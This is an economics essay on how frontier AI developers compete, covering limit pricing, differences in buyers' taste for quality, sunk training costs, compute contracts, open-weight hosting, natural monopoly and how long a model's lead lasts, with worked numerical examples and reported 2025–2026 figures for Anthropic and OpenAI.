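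A firm wins when its model has the larger gap between value to buyers and cost. If the better model cost 7 to serve, its extra cost of 6 would exceed its extra value of 5. The rival would then win every customer at a price of 2, because the other firm would lose money by charging less than 7.

When buyers are identical, a capability lead earns the leader the same profit as a cost lead of the same size. In the running example, suppose both firms have a cost of 30 but every buyer would pay 10 more for the leader's model. The leader charges 40, sells 70 units and earns 700, as it did with a cost lead of 10.

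### Buyers who value quality differently

Some buyers of AI value a better model more than others do. A company that wants short summaries of its emails may gain almost nothing from a model that can also design a protein, while a drug developer might pay a great deal for it. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in 1982 how two sellers whose products differ in quality can both make a profit when buyers' tastes differ.

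In a simple version, the leader's model has a quality of 2 and the rival's has 1, and both cost nothing to serve. Buyers' taste for quality, t, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer gains 2t − p₁ from the leader's model and t − p₂ from the rival's, buys whichever gives the larger gain, and buys neither if both would be a loss.

The buyer who is indifferent between the two models has a taste of p₁ − p₂, and everyone with a stronger taste buys from the leader. The rival sells to buyers with tastes between p₂ and p₁ − p₂. The shares of buyers are therefore

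leader: 1 − p₁ + p₂

rival: p₁ − 2p₂

Each firm sets its price to maximise price times share. The leader's best price is (1 + p₂) ÷ 2 and the rival's is p₁ ÷ 4, and the only prices that satisfy both conditions are p₁ = 4/7 and p₂ = 1/7. The leader sells to 4/7 of the buyers, the rival sells to 2/7, and the remaining 1/7 buy nothing.

The leader could take every customer only by giving its model away, because the buyers who care least about quality would pay almost nothing extra for a better model. It earns more by charging a higher price and leaving those buyers to the rival. The rival then has half as many customers as the leader and charges them a quarter as much, so its profit is an eighth of the leader's.

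The rival survives because tastes differ widely. If tastes ran only from 1 to 1.8, the leader would charge 1 and every buyer would choose its model, even if the rival's were free. With evenly spread tastes and no serving costs, the rival sells nothing if the keenest buyer values quality no more than twice as much as the least keen. Tastes for AI capability almost certainly vary by more than that across the whole market. They may vary much less among, say, drug developers, so a developer with a better model could shut its rivals out of one kind of work while they still sell for others.

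The weaker model does even better if it is cheaper to serve. If the leader's model costs 0.5 per unit to serve and the rival's still costs nothing, the leader's price rises to 6/7 and the rival's to 3/14. The rival then sells to 6/14 of the buyers and the leader to 5/14, although the leader still makes more profit.

So far the leader has sold only one model, but real developers sell several. If the leader in the original example added a cheap model identical to the rival's, competition would push the price of both to zero. The rival would earn nothing, but the leader's profit would also fall, from about 0.33 to 0.25, because it could charge only 1/2 for its better model and would sell it to half the buyers. A leader interested only in today's profit would therefore leave the cheap end of the market to the rival.

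In practice, leading developers do compete in the market for less capable AI. Sacra lists Sonnet 5.5 at a fifth of Claude Fable 5.1's price per token. Differences in taste therefore protect weaker developers less than the two-model example suggests. Leaders may compete there because open-weight models have already pushed down the price of less capable AI, leaving them little to lose by selling it too.

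### A model with both limited computing and varied tastes

Zhang and Zhang combine limited computing with buyers who have different preferences. In their model, each developer's price has three parts:

price = base cost + κ ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use) + 1 ÷ (1 − market share)

The base cost covers things like electricity. The middle term is a congestion premium, and κ (kappa) sets how quickly it rises as the chips fill up. If κ is 0.1, the premium is 0.2 when half the capacity is in use, 1 at 90% and 10 at 99%. The last term is the developer's markup, which grows with its market share because a larger developer loses proportionally fewer customers when it raises its price.

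A developer's market share depends on its capability, its price and a random preference that differs from buyer to buyer (a logit model). Suppose two developers have the same base cost and plenty of computing, and one has three times the other's capability. If buyers are moderately sensitive to capability (θ = 2 in the paper's notation), the better developer gets about two thirds of the market. It charges 3 above its cost and the other charges 1.5 above, so it makes four times as much profit from twice the sales.

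Limited computing capacity reduces the advantage of having a better model. The developer with the better model attracts more customers, so if both developers have the same number of chips, it runs out of capacity first. It then raises its price, and some buyers switch to the competitor. Many companies already use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear, according to Sacra.

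The model is useful for separating the effects of scarce computing from those of market power, but it cannot be used to predict whether a rival will survive. A logit model assumes that some buyers will always prefer each seller strongly enough to buy from it, so even an enormous lead leaves the rival with a few customers. These varied preferences also keep prices above marginal cost. Zhang and Zhang credit capacity limits instead, but the congestion premium is itself part of marginal cost, and their formula gives every developer a markup of at least 1 even when computing is plentiful.

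### When a lead excludes a rival

To exclude a rival, a leader has to offer every buyer a better deal than the rival could offer at cost, and it needs enough computing to serve them all. More computing alone does not exclude a rival, because a smaller developer with the same products and marginal cost can slightly undercut any price that earns the larger one a profit, and sell as much as it can supply. The exception is when the larger developer has bought so much computing that the smaller one cannot get any. This danger is more serious in a shortage, especially for a newcomer.

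A cost lead can exclude a rival, but only if the products are close substitutes. Zanchettin (2003), in *Differentiated duopoly with asymmetric costs*, worked out how close they have to be. The model uses a number γ (gamma), which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With the numbers of the running example, the prices at which the two firms can sell q₁ and q₂ units are

p₁ = 100 − q₁ − γq₂

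p₂ = 100 − q₂ − γq₁

Under price competition, the rival sells nothing if

(100 − c₂) ÷ (100 − c₁) ≤ γ ÷ (2 − γ²)

With costs of 20 for the leader and 30 for the rival, the left side is 0.875, and the rival is excluded only if γ is above about 0.95. A rival with a cost of 50 is easier to exclude, but γ still has to be above about 0.82. So a fairly small difference between the products can keep a rival in the market even if its costs are 50% higher than the leader's.

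It may not save the rival's profits, though. If γ is 0.9, the leader charges about 30.1 and sells 53 units, while the rival charges about 33.5 and sells 19. The rival makes 26% of the sales but only 11% of the combined profit, earning 66 per period to the leader's 536. It would still have to pay for training out of that 66.

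## Why large training costs change the result

The limit-pricing result depends on a comparison of the two firms' unit costs. When training is expensive, "unit cost" could mean either marginal cost or average cost, and the predicted winner can depend on which one is used.

Suppose two developers face the demand of the running example, 100 minus the price. The first spent 700 on training and has a marginal cost of 20. The second spent 100 and has a marginal cost of 25. At sales of 70 units, the first firm's average cost is 30 and the second's is about 26. The second firm has the lower average cost at any level of sales up to 120 units, which is more than buyers would take if the product were free. But the first firm wins the market, because neither firm can recover what it spent on training, so only marginal cost affects the lowest price each will accept. The first firm charges 25, sells 75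 units and earns 375 above its serving costs.

The firm that has won every customer is still 325 short of repaying its training costs, so it would have done better not to train a model. To predict what happens in such a market, one needs to know when each firm pays for training, what it expects its competitor to do, and whether it can recover the money by leaving the market.

### Three outcomes from the same costs

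Suppose both firms have a marginal cost of 20 and a training cost of 700. The same costs can lead to a price of 30, 60 or 20. These numbers, like all those in the running example, are illustrative.

The price is 30 if a firm can enter the market, sell for a while and recover its training cost when it leaves. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig called this a contestable market in their 1982 book *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure*. One firm serves the whole market, but it cannot charge more than its average cost. If it charged 40, it would sell 60 units and make a profit of 500 after paying for training. A rival could then enter at 39, sell 61 units, make a profit of 459 and leave as soon as the first firm responded. At 30, the first firm's revenue of 2,100 just covers its serving costs of 1,400 and its training cost of 700, so a rival has nothing to gain by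 entering.

The American airline industry became a concentrated oligopoly after deregulation, although in the early 1980s it had looked like a good example of a contestable market because an airline could move its planes to another route. The theory of contestable markets fits training runs less well than planes, because the cost of a training run is almost entirely sunk.

If training is a sunk cost, the first firm to train a model can charge the monopoly price of 60. Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* (1987). Suppose one firm has trained its model and the other is deciding whether to follow. Like the newcomer with an entry cost of 100 in the earlier example, the second firm stays out, because competition would bring the price down to 20 and it would never recover its training cost of 700. The first firm can then sell 40 units at 60 and make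 a profit of 900 after training costs. Even a very small sunk cost can have this effect, because the prospect of fierce competition after entry deters newcomers and so protects the monopolist.

The price is 20 if both firms have already trained. They sell 80 units between them and earn nothing above their serving costs, so each loses the 700 it spent on training. Neither gains by closing, because closing would not recover that money.

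| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival can enter and leave freely | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Training is sunk and the rival stays out | 60 | 40 | 900 |
| Both firms have trained | 20 | 80 | −700 each |

The last outcome can occur even when both firms act rationally. Suppose they must decide at the same time whether to train. A firm gains 900 if it trains alone and loses 700 if both train, so each wants to do the opposite of the other. In the equilibrium where both firms are equally likely to train, that probability is 900 ÷ 1,600, or about 56%. There is then a 49% chance that exactly one firm trains, a 32% chance that both do, and a 19% chance that neither does.

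AI in 2026 is closest to the last row of the table because several developers have already trained strong models. Their prices may still stay above marginal cost, since their models differ and computing is scarce. A developer may also accept a loss on one model to keep the staff and knowledge it needs for the next.

### The recovery condition

With marginal costs of 20 and 30, the leader charges 30, sells 70 units and earns 700 above its serving costs. If training cost it 700, it breaks even exactly. In general, a limit-pricing leader repays its training only if

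(c₂ − c₁) × Q(c₂) ≥ F

where F is the cost of developing the model. In words, the cost lead times sales must be at least the training cost. This is the recovery condition. Sales here means everything the developer sells while the model is on offer, so a model that sells for twice as long can repay roughly twice as much.

The leader can win every customer and still not recover its training cost. If the rival's marginal cost is 29 instead of 30, the leader earns 9 × 71 = 639, which is 61 less than the 700 it spent on training. If training cost more than 1,600, the most a monopolist could earn in this market, no cost lead would be large enough to recover it.

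A larger market makes the condition easier to meet. With twice as many buyers at every price, the leader would need a cost lead of about 4.6, rather than 10, to repay the 700 spent on training. But if the developers responded by raising that spending to 1,400, the required lead would return to 10.

For a leader with a better model, the capability lead V joins the cost lead on the left side of the condition:

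(V + c₂ − c₁) × Q(c₂) ≥ F

The condition also applies where limit pricing does not drive the rival out. When the two products were close but imperfect substitutes (γ = 0.9), the leader earned 536 and the rival earned 66. If each model had cost 700 to develop, neither developer would have recovered that cost. A market can therefore support two sellers of existing models even if neither has a reason to train another.

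### How much of an AI developer's cost is fixed

Most of Anthropic's costs in 2025 did not depend directly on sales, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI put the company's total spending at $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion going to computing for research, $2.7 billion (about 28%) to serving, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Serving was an even smaller share of spending at the two Chinese developers that had published accounts: 12% at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, and 3% at Z.ai in the first half.

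Epoch AI relied on press reports for Anthropic and calls its estimates "somewhat speculative". A draft of Anthropic's prospectus later listed operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Epoch AI's two computing estimates add up to $6.8 billion, fairly close to the prospectus figure, but its estimate of total expenses was about $3 billion too low. If Epoch AI's serving estimate was right, serving was only about a fifth of Anthropic's costs.

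Sales then grew much faster than computing costs. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion, while its computing and infrastructure expense rose less than fourfold, from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports the same trend by quarter. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. This would happen if much of the cost were fixed, though Anthropic may also have made its models cheaper to serve or sold more of its expensive ones.

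The prospectus combines research and serving in that one expense, so it gives only a rough upper limit on the cost of serving. Between the two half-years, Anthropic's computing expense grew by $6.6 billion and its revenue by $15.1 billion, or 44 cents of extra computing per extra dollar of revenue. Serving accounted for at most 44 cents of each extra dollar, unless Anthropic cut its research computing, which seems very unlikely.

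Kahn reports a lower figure. Serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That implies the 85% gross margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. However, Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which is more than the whole $8.945 billion expense. Either the two articles define the costs differently or one of them is mistaken, so the 15 cents is only a rough guide.

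Even an accurate figure for the cost of serving a model might leave out costs other than computing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them. Any commission on a sale is a marginal cost, however little computing the customer uses. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI developers to publish how many tokens they process and the cost per token, much as American oil companies must report the average cost of producing a barrel.

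These figures allow a crude test of the recovery condition. If serving its models cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $13.9 billion more than that. This exceeds its total operating expenses for 2025, when it did much of the work on the models it was selling, so those models have probably repaid their development costs. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million in that half-year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), partly because it was already paying to develop more expensive successors. When research spending grows this quickly, a developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable.

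### What an imitator has to pay

A competitor might reach the same capability for much less than the leader spent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of a developer's spending on research computing goes into the final runs that produce its released models. The rest goes to experiments, training data generation, and models the developer never releases. They put the share for final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax over twelve-month periods ending in 2025.

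An imitator that knows which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments. It may learn this from publications and rumours, or by studying how the leader's model behaves. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. The imitator can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation.

In the running example, copying discoveries that cost 700 to make would cost a rival 9.6% as much, or 67. If the products were identical, a higher-cost rival would be unwise to pay even that, because it would sell nothing. In the example with slightly different products, the rival earned 66, so it would have lost only 1 after paying to copy the discoveries. The leader earned 536, so it would have lost 164 if it had paid the full 700, despite winning most of the sales. Cheap imitation helps a rival survive, but it can also remove the leader's reason to fund discoveries.

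How much imitators save in practice is uncertain. If they skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than of a frontier developer's. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost Denain and Wu could estimate only very roughly. They consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

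The companies' total budgets may be more informative than these shares. MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over the periods studied, each less than a twentieth of OpenAI's $5 billion. Their models were weaker, so these figures don't measure the cost of matching the frontier, but they suggest that a developer can follow some way behind the leader for a small fraction of its spending.

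### Contracts that turn serving into a sunk cost

Developers also commit to costs other than training in advance. Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its near-term costs are largely fixed, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. They compare it to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not it fills the seats. Costs and revenue can therefore grow at quite different rates from quarter to quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs rose by 64% and its revenue by 144%. In the third, costs rose by 77% and revenue by 47%.

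Such contracts lower the price a developer will accept when business is bad. Suppose chip rental makes up 15 of each firm's marginal cost in the running example, so the leader's cost of 20 is 15 for chips and 5 for everything else. If the leader rents chips only when a customer needs them, it refuses any price below 20. If it has signed a contract it cannot cancel and some of the chips are idle, it owes the 15 even if it turns the customer away, so any price above 5 is better than no sale.

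If demand drops to 60 minus the price and both firms rent chips as needed, the leader charges 30, sells 30 units and earns 300. If both have instead signed long contracts and have plenty of idle chips, the rival can no longer avoid 15 of its cost of 30 per unit. It will sell at any price above 15, so the leader has to charge 15. The leader then sells 45 units and earns 450 above its avoidable costs. But if it had reserved enough chips for the 70 units it once expected to sell, it owes 1,050 for them and loses 600.

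The price falls this far because the rival also has idle chips. If the leader alone had signed a contract, the rival's cost and the price would both still be 30, and the leader would lose 300 instead of 600. A slump is therefore most dangerous for a developer whose competitors also have chips they cannot return.

Reselling unused capacity would limit the damage. If a developer can rent out its idle chips for 12 per unit, serving a customer means giving up that 12 in rent, so it has no reason to sell below 17. This would work well if one developer lost customers while the industry was still short of computing, but badly if every developer had too many chips at once.

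The November amendment to Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with payments stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so Anthropic would have to increase its revenue to cover these payments from sales, even before paying its staff.

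*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of computing deals in the October version of the filing, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that total. Dina reports that Anthropic's contract with Google requires it to pay the difference if it spends less than it promised. Customers have promised Anthropic far less. According to Kahn, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver as of June 2026.

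Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little computing, and may not have the revenue to pay if it orders too much. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. That leaves some room for growth to fall short of expectations, but a price war could reduce revenue even if usage grew as forecast.

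The contracts may also discourage newcomers by making the threat of a low price credible. A developer that has already paid for its chips has good reason to keep them in use, and a newcomer that expects this might decide not to train a model.

A developer that cannot pay its bills may still go bankrupt. Tully reports that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its stock market listing, so it could withstand losses that would bankrupt a smaller company. Even bankruptcy might not raise prices much, because the trained model and the chips would still exist. A new owner could buy them cheaply and keep serving customers without the old debts.

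### Competing without paying for training

A company that hosts an open-weight model has no training cost to recover. It can rent chips, start serving, and stop when the business is no longer profitable. This makes hosting much closer to Baumol's contestable market than training is. If many hosts offer the same model and have similar costs, competition should bring its price down to roughly the cost of serving it.

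The price at which hosts can serve open-weight models limits what the leading developers can charge. Suppose hosts can serve an open-weight model for 25 per unit, the leader's cost is 20 per unit, and every buyer would pay 5 more for the leader's model. The leader charges 30 and sells 75 units, as many as the hosts would have sold at 25. It earns 750, which covers a training cost of 700. Then somebody releases a better open-weight model, and buyers will pay only 2 more for the leader's. The leader has to charge 27 to keep selling 75 units, and it earns 525, which no longer covers its training cost. The hosts make no sales in either case, so their market share would not reflect their effect on the leader's price.

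Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, likewise argues that in the October 2026 market, open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. Meta had just released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later published the weights of a second model, Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model so far. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business through which to sell them.

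If hosts compete the price of open-weight models down to their own serving costs, hosting will not repay the cost of training them. The supply of new open-weight models therefore depends on developers with other reasons to publish them, such as attracting researchers, supporting another product or weakening a competitor. If those reasons disappeared, hosts could keep serving the existing models, but these would fall further behind the leading developers' models with each new generation.

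### Natural monopoly or a few large firms

In the running example, one firm can train a model and supply 70 units at a total cost of 2,100. Two firms with the same costs would spend 2,800 for the same 70 units, because each would train its own model. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Water and electricity networks are standard examples, and governments often own them or regulate their prices.

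Tejas Narechania, a legal scholar, argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and where a product improves as more people use it. RAND, an American research organisation, examined the same question for general-purpose models in a 2024 report, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. Both works predate the computing contracts and revenue growth of 2026, so they are a better guide to the theory than to the current market.

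The market may end up with more than one firm even though a single firm would be the cheapest arrangement. Two firms may both train models, as in the last of the three timing cases, and then keep selling because their training costs are sunk. Buyers may also gain enough from having different models to justify the duplicated training.

The saving from having one firm also shrinks as the market grows, if the cost of training stays the same. With ten times as many buyers, one firm could supply 700 units for 14,700, and two could do it for 15,400. The second training run would add about 5% to the total cost instead of a third. On this reasoning, the growth of AI should make room for more developers.

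John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why a market may never have room for many firms, even as it grows. Sutton distinguished between sunk costs fixed by technology, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory, and those that firms choose, such as advertising and research. If firms can attract buyers by spending more on research, a larger market gives each of them a reason to spend more, so their sunk costs rise with the market.

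A version of Sutton's model shows how this works. Buyers have a fixed total budget and choose whichever product offers the most quality for its price. Firms first choose how much to spend on quality, then compete in quantities, as in Cournot competition. Suppose that buyers spend 900 in total and that doubling a product's quality multiplies its training cost by eight. The results are as follows.

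| Number of firms | Each firm's earnings above serving cost | Each firm's training cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| 4 | 56 | 84 | −28 |

The market has room for three firms. If buyers spend 3,600 instead, every number in the last three columns is four times as large, so there is still room for only three. If the training cost had stayed at 89, the larger market would have had room for six.

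The number of firms depends on how steeply training costs rise with quality. If a 1% increase in quality raises the training cost by β%, N firms can cover their costs only if

2(N − 1)² ÷ N ≤ β

In the example, β is 3. A β of 5 would allow four firms, and a β below 1 would allow only one. When quality is expensive to improve, no firm finds it worthwhile to outspend the others by enough to push them out. For AI, β is hard to measure because quality here means what buyers will pay for, not a test score.

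The model relies on fairly gentle price competition. If two firms with identical products competed as in the Bertrand model, neither could recover any of its training costs, so the market would support only one. Sutton's theory predicts that tougher price competition leaves fewer firms. The market's capacity to support more than one frontier AI developer therefore depends partly on the differences between models and the shortages of computing that keep prices above marginal cost.

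Spending so far fits the theory. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has been growing about threefold a year. Developers have used the market's growth to pay for larger research programmes, so a small developer cannot count on that growth to bring the frontier within its reach.

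## How long a lead lasts

In the textbook result, the leader's cost stays below the rival's forever. AI developers gain and lose the lead as new models come out, so each has a limited time to profit from it.

### Why leads come in jumps

To improve its product, a developer has to commit to a whole training run without knowing how good the finished model will be, and a half-finished run gives it little to sell. Economists call this kind of investment lumpy because it can't be made in small increments. The product therefore stays much the same between releases and then improves all at once.

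With lumpy investment, the lead can alternate between developers even if both improve at the same rate. Suppose one developer releases a model every January, May and September, and another every March, July and November. Suppose also that each new model is one step better than the best one on the market. The lead then changes every two months, and each developer is ahead for half the year.

How long a lead lasts also depends on luck. Suppose the leader is one step ahead, both developers release new models on the same day, and each model independently improves on its predecessor by either one step or three, with equal probability. The rival has a 25% chance of moving ahead, by gaining three steps while the leader gains one. The leader has the same chance of extending its lead to three steps. The rival could not then overtake the leader at the next release, because it can gain at most two steps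 on the leader at a time.

### Leapfrogging when anyone can buy the technology

*The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) studies how such jumps affect limit pricing. In each period, two firms with identical products compete as in the basic limit-pricing model. The best available technology improves at unpredictable times, and in any period a firm can pay a lump sum for the newest technology and use it from the next period on.

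In the running example, the leader's cost is 20 and the rival's is 30. Suppose a new technology would cut either firm's cost to 10. If only the rival buys it, the price falls to 20, and the rival sells 80 units and earns 800 per period. If both buy it, the price falls to 10 and neither firm earns anything to cover the purchase. As in the earlier decision about whether to train a model, each firm wants to invest only if the other does not.

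Michael Riordan and David Salant offered a solution in 1994. In their model, one firm does all the investing, and it invests so often that the other never finds it worthwhile to catch up. Buyers gain nothing from the improvements because the other firm's old cost still sets the price, and the leader spends all its profits on staying ahead.

Iskhakov and colleagues show that this outcome depends on rather special assumptions. The higher-cost firm may overtake the leader, which is called leapfrogging, if the technology sometimes stops improving, if the firms invest simultaneously or in an unpredictable order, or if investing is cheap compared with one period's profit.

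In one of their examples, both firms start with a cost of 5. The first firm invests in a technology that lowers its cost to 1.67, but the price stays at 5 because the second firm's cost has not changed. Later the second firm invests in a technology with a cost of zero, and the price drops to 1.67, the first firm's cost. Prices in the model stay flat for long stretches and fall suddenly when the other firm takes the lead, which might look like a price war to an observer.

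The firms also tend to invest more often than would be best for society, though the waste is usually small. In the paper's solved examples, the median outcome achieved over 95% of the greatest possible gain to buyers and firms combined.

Leapfrogging is common in the model but not inevitable. In one example where the firms take turns to invest, 7,817 of the 8,913 equilibria involve leapfrogging. In another, where they decide simultaneously, only about 2 million of 14.3 million do. The theory gives no reason to treat the equilibria as equally likely, so these counts are not probabilities. If investing is worthwhile at all, the simultaneous version always has an equilibrium in which one firm does all the investing and leads forever.

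The model probably makes leapfrogging look easier than it is for AI developers. Its firms buy their technology from outsiders, so a firm that has fallen behind can jump to the front for the same price the leader would pay. A frontier AI developer can get chips and published methods this way, but it has to discover much of the rest itself. Firms in the model also never enter or exit the market, and a firm without customers can wait for its next chance at no cost, whereas an AI developer has to keep paying its researchers.

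### GPT-5's four months

A model's tenure is the time from its release as its developer's leading product until the developer replaces it or a competitor overtakes it. A short tenure makes the recovery condition harder to meet. Epoch AI tested this on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months of its release.

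OpenAI does not publish revenue for individual models, so the estimates cover everything it sold in those four months, including older models. Epoch AI revised the estimates in March 2026, mainly because new information pointed to higher serving costs.

| GPT-5's tenure, August to December 2025 | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Cost of serving, including free users | $4 billion |
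| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

By this estimate, OpenAI recovered about 40% of the research spending. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to recover all of it.

The ten-month recovery time depends heavily on the gross margin, which Epoch AI estimates at about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval from 25% to 45%. At 25%, recovery would take about 13 months, and at 45%, just over seven. If gross profit had tripled every year, as OpenAI's revenue was doing, recovery would have taken about eight months.

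Counting other costs would lengthen the recovery time. OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion over the four months. Epoch AI leaves this payment out because it concerns how the two companies divide the profit. But money that goes to Microsoft cannot pay for OpenAI's research, and subtracting it would raise the recovery time to 25 months. The salaries, marketing and administration needed to run the business would absorb almost all of the original $2 billion, leaving almost nothing to recover the research spending.

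The $5 billion is also debatable. Epoch AI found no clear way to assign research spending to one model, and chose to count from April 2025, when OpenAI released its earlier reasoning model o3. GPT-5 also drew on the research behind o3 and its predecessor o1, so the true cost could be higher. But some of the work between April and August must have been for later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates its cost. It is also unclear how to treat failed experiments. The ten-month figure is best read as an illustration of the problem.

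Even a ten-month tenure would not have made OpenAI profitable if it had kept spending on research at the same rate. By the time it had recovered the $5 billion, it would have spent another $12.5 billion on research for later models. A longer tenure helps only if the developer can also spend less on research, or if the next model earns much more.

Losing money on a model can still be a sensible investment. As Epoch AI points out, a new model shows that the company is making progress, which attracts customers and investors, and some of the research carries over to later models. GPT-5 may also be a poor guide to 2026, since Anthropic's revenue after serving costs in the first half of that year exceeded its operating expenses for all of 2025. A developer with sales like those can tolerate a shorter tenure, including when safety work delays a release.

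### Reinvested profit against imitation

A developer that is ahead earns more, and it can spend the extra money on getting further ahead. Meanwhile, its competitors copy what it has done. A simple rule combines the two effects:

next lead = current lead × (1 + growth rate − erosion rate)

In the earlier example, where the leader has a capability lead of 10 and both firms have a marginal cost of 30, the leader earns 700 from each model. If it spends all 700 on research, and every 350 adds 1 to its lead, the lead grows by 2, or 20%. Its profit is proportional to its lead, so the growth rate stays at 20%. The table shows what happens if imitation erodes 10% or 30% of the lead between releases.

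| Releases from now | Lead with 10% erosion | Leader's profit | Lead with 30% erosion | Leader's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 700 | 10.0 | 700 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 1,127 | 5.9 | 413 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 1,816 | 3.5 | 244 |

The larger rate decides whether the lead grows or shrinks. The size of the lead at the start does not matter.

This rule assumes that a firm can spend only what it earns. The rival in the example earns nothing, so it can't do any research. But an AI developer can raise money from investors or use the profits of another business. Suppose erosion is 10%, and investors give the rival 350 for each release, which reduces the leader's advantage by 1. The lead then stays at exactly 10. If they give the rival 700, it overtakes the leader at the eighth release without having sold anything.

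Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked third on a popular leaderboard, counting only each developer's best model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) treats this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier. But xAI did not stay at the frontier. It now belongs to SpaceX, which rents much of its computing to Anthropic.

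Investors can also enlarge a lead if they prefer to back the company that is already ahead, because it can then spend far more than its profits on the next model. They can tolerate losses for many years. Epoch AI cites the precedent of Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year.

### Learning from sales

A firm may also get better at supplying its product by selling more of it, which economists call learning by doing. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) asked whether this learning makes leads grow. In their model, two firms with somewhat different products compete for one buyer after another, and each sale reduces the seller's future costs.

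Cabral and Riordan define "increasing dominance" to mean that the leading firm is more likely than its rival to win the next sale. In a stronger version, the leader's chance also rises with the length of its lead. Both hold if the firms care very little or a great deal about future profits, but may not hold in between. Cabral and Riordan constructed examples in which a firm finishes learning after two sales and neither kind of dominance occurs.

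Learning doesn't necessarily make the firms richer. Suppose both firms in the running example start with a cost of 30, and whichever makes the sales in the first period can supply the product for 20 in the second. That advantage is worth 700, so each firm will lose up to 700 in the first period to gain it. The price falls to about 21, and the winner sells 79 units at a loss of about 9 each. Buyers receive the whole benefit in advance. In Cabral and Riordan's model, the ability to learn can even leave firms worse off, although society as a whole gains.

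*The economics of predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2012) separates two reasons for such low prices. A firm wants to move down its own learning curve (the advantage-building motive) and to keep its rival from learning (the advantage-denying motive). In the example, the firm that reaches a cost of 20 would lose its profit of 700 per period if the rival made enough sales to reach 20 as well. It may therefore accept a lower profit now to keep those sales from the rival.

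In their simulations, firms often price aggressively in a way that resembles predation, and competition later declines. But the same costs and demand can usually also support an equilibrium with much milder pricing. If firms expect very low prices to drive a competitor out, they set prices low enough to do so. A price war among AI developers could therefore start because their expectations changed, even if their costs did not.

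It is unclear how much AI developers learn from sales. Serving more requests gives engineers more chances to find ways to cut costs, and users' conversations can provide training data. However, Korinek and Vipra do not consider user data the main source of model improvement. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if additional data soon becomes less useful.

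Customers learn as well. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a company that builds a product on a developer's AI model and gradually learns to use it better. Some of this knowledge is useless with any other model. If such learning is strong enough, the developer charges a low fee at first so that the customer gains experience and stays when a competitor arrives. If it is weak, the developer charges a high fee and lets the customer go.

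A lead from customers' learning therefore depends on how much of their experience transfers to other models. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, the blogger thomaaaskirk points out that programmers can change models by altering one setting in their tools. A bank that has spent a year testing one model for a particular job would probably find switching harder.

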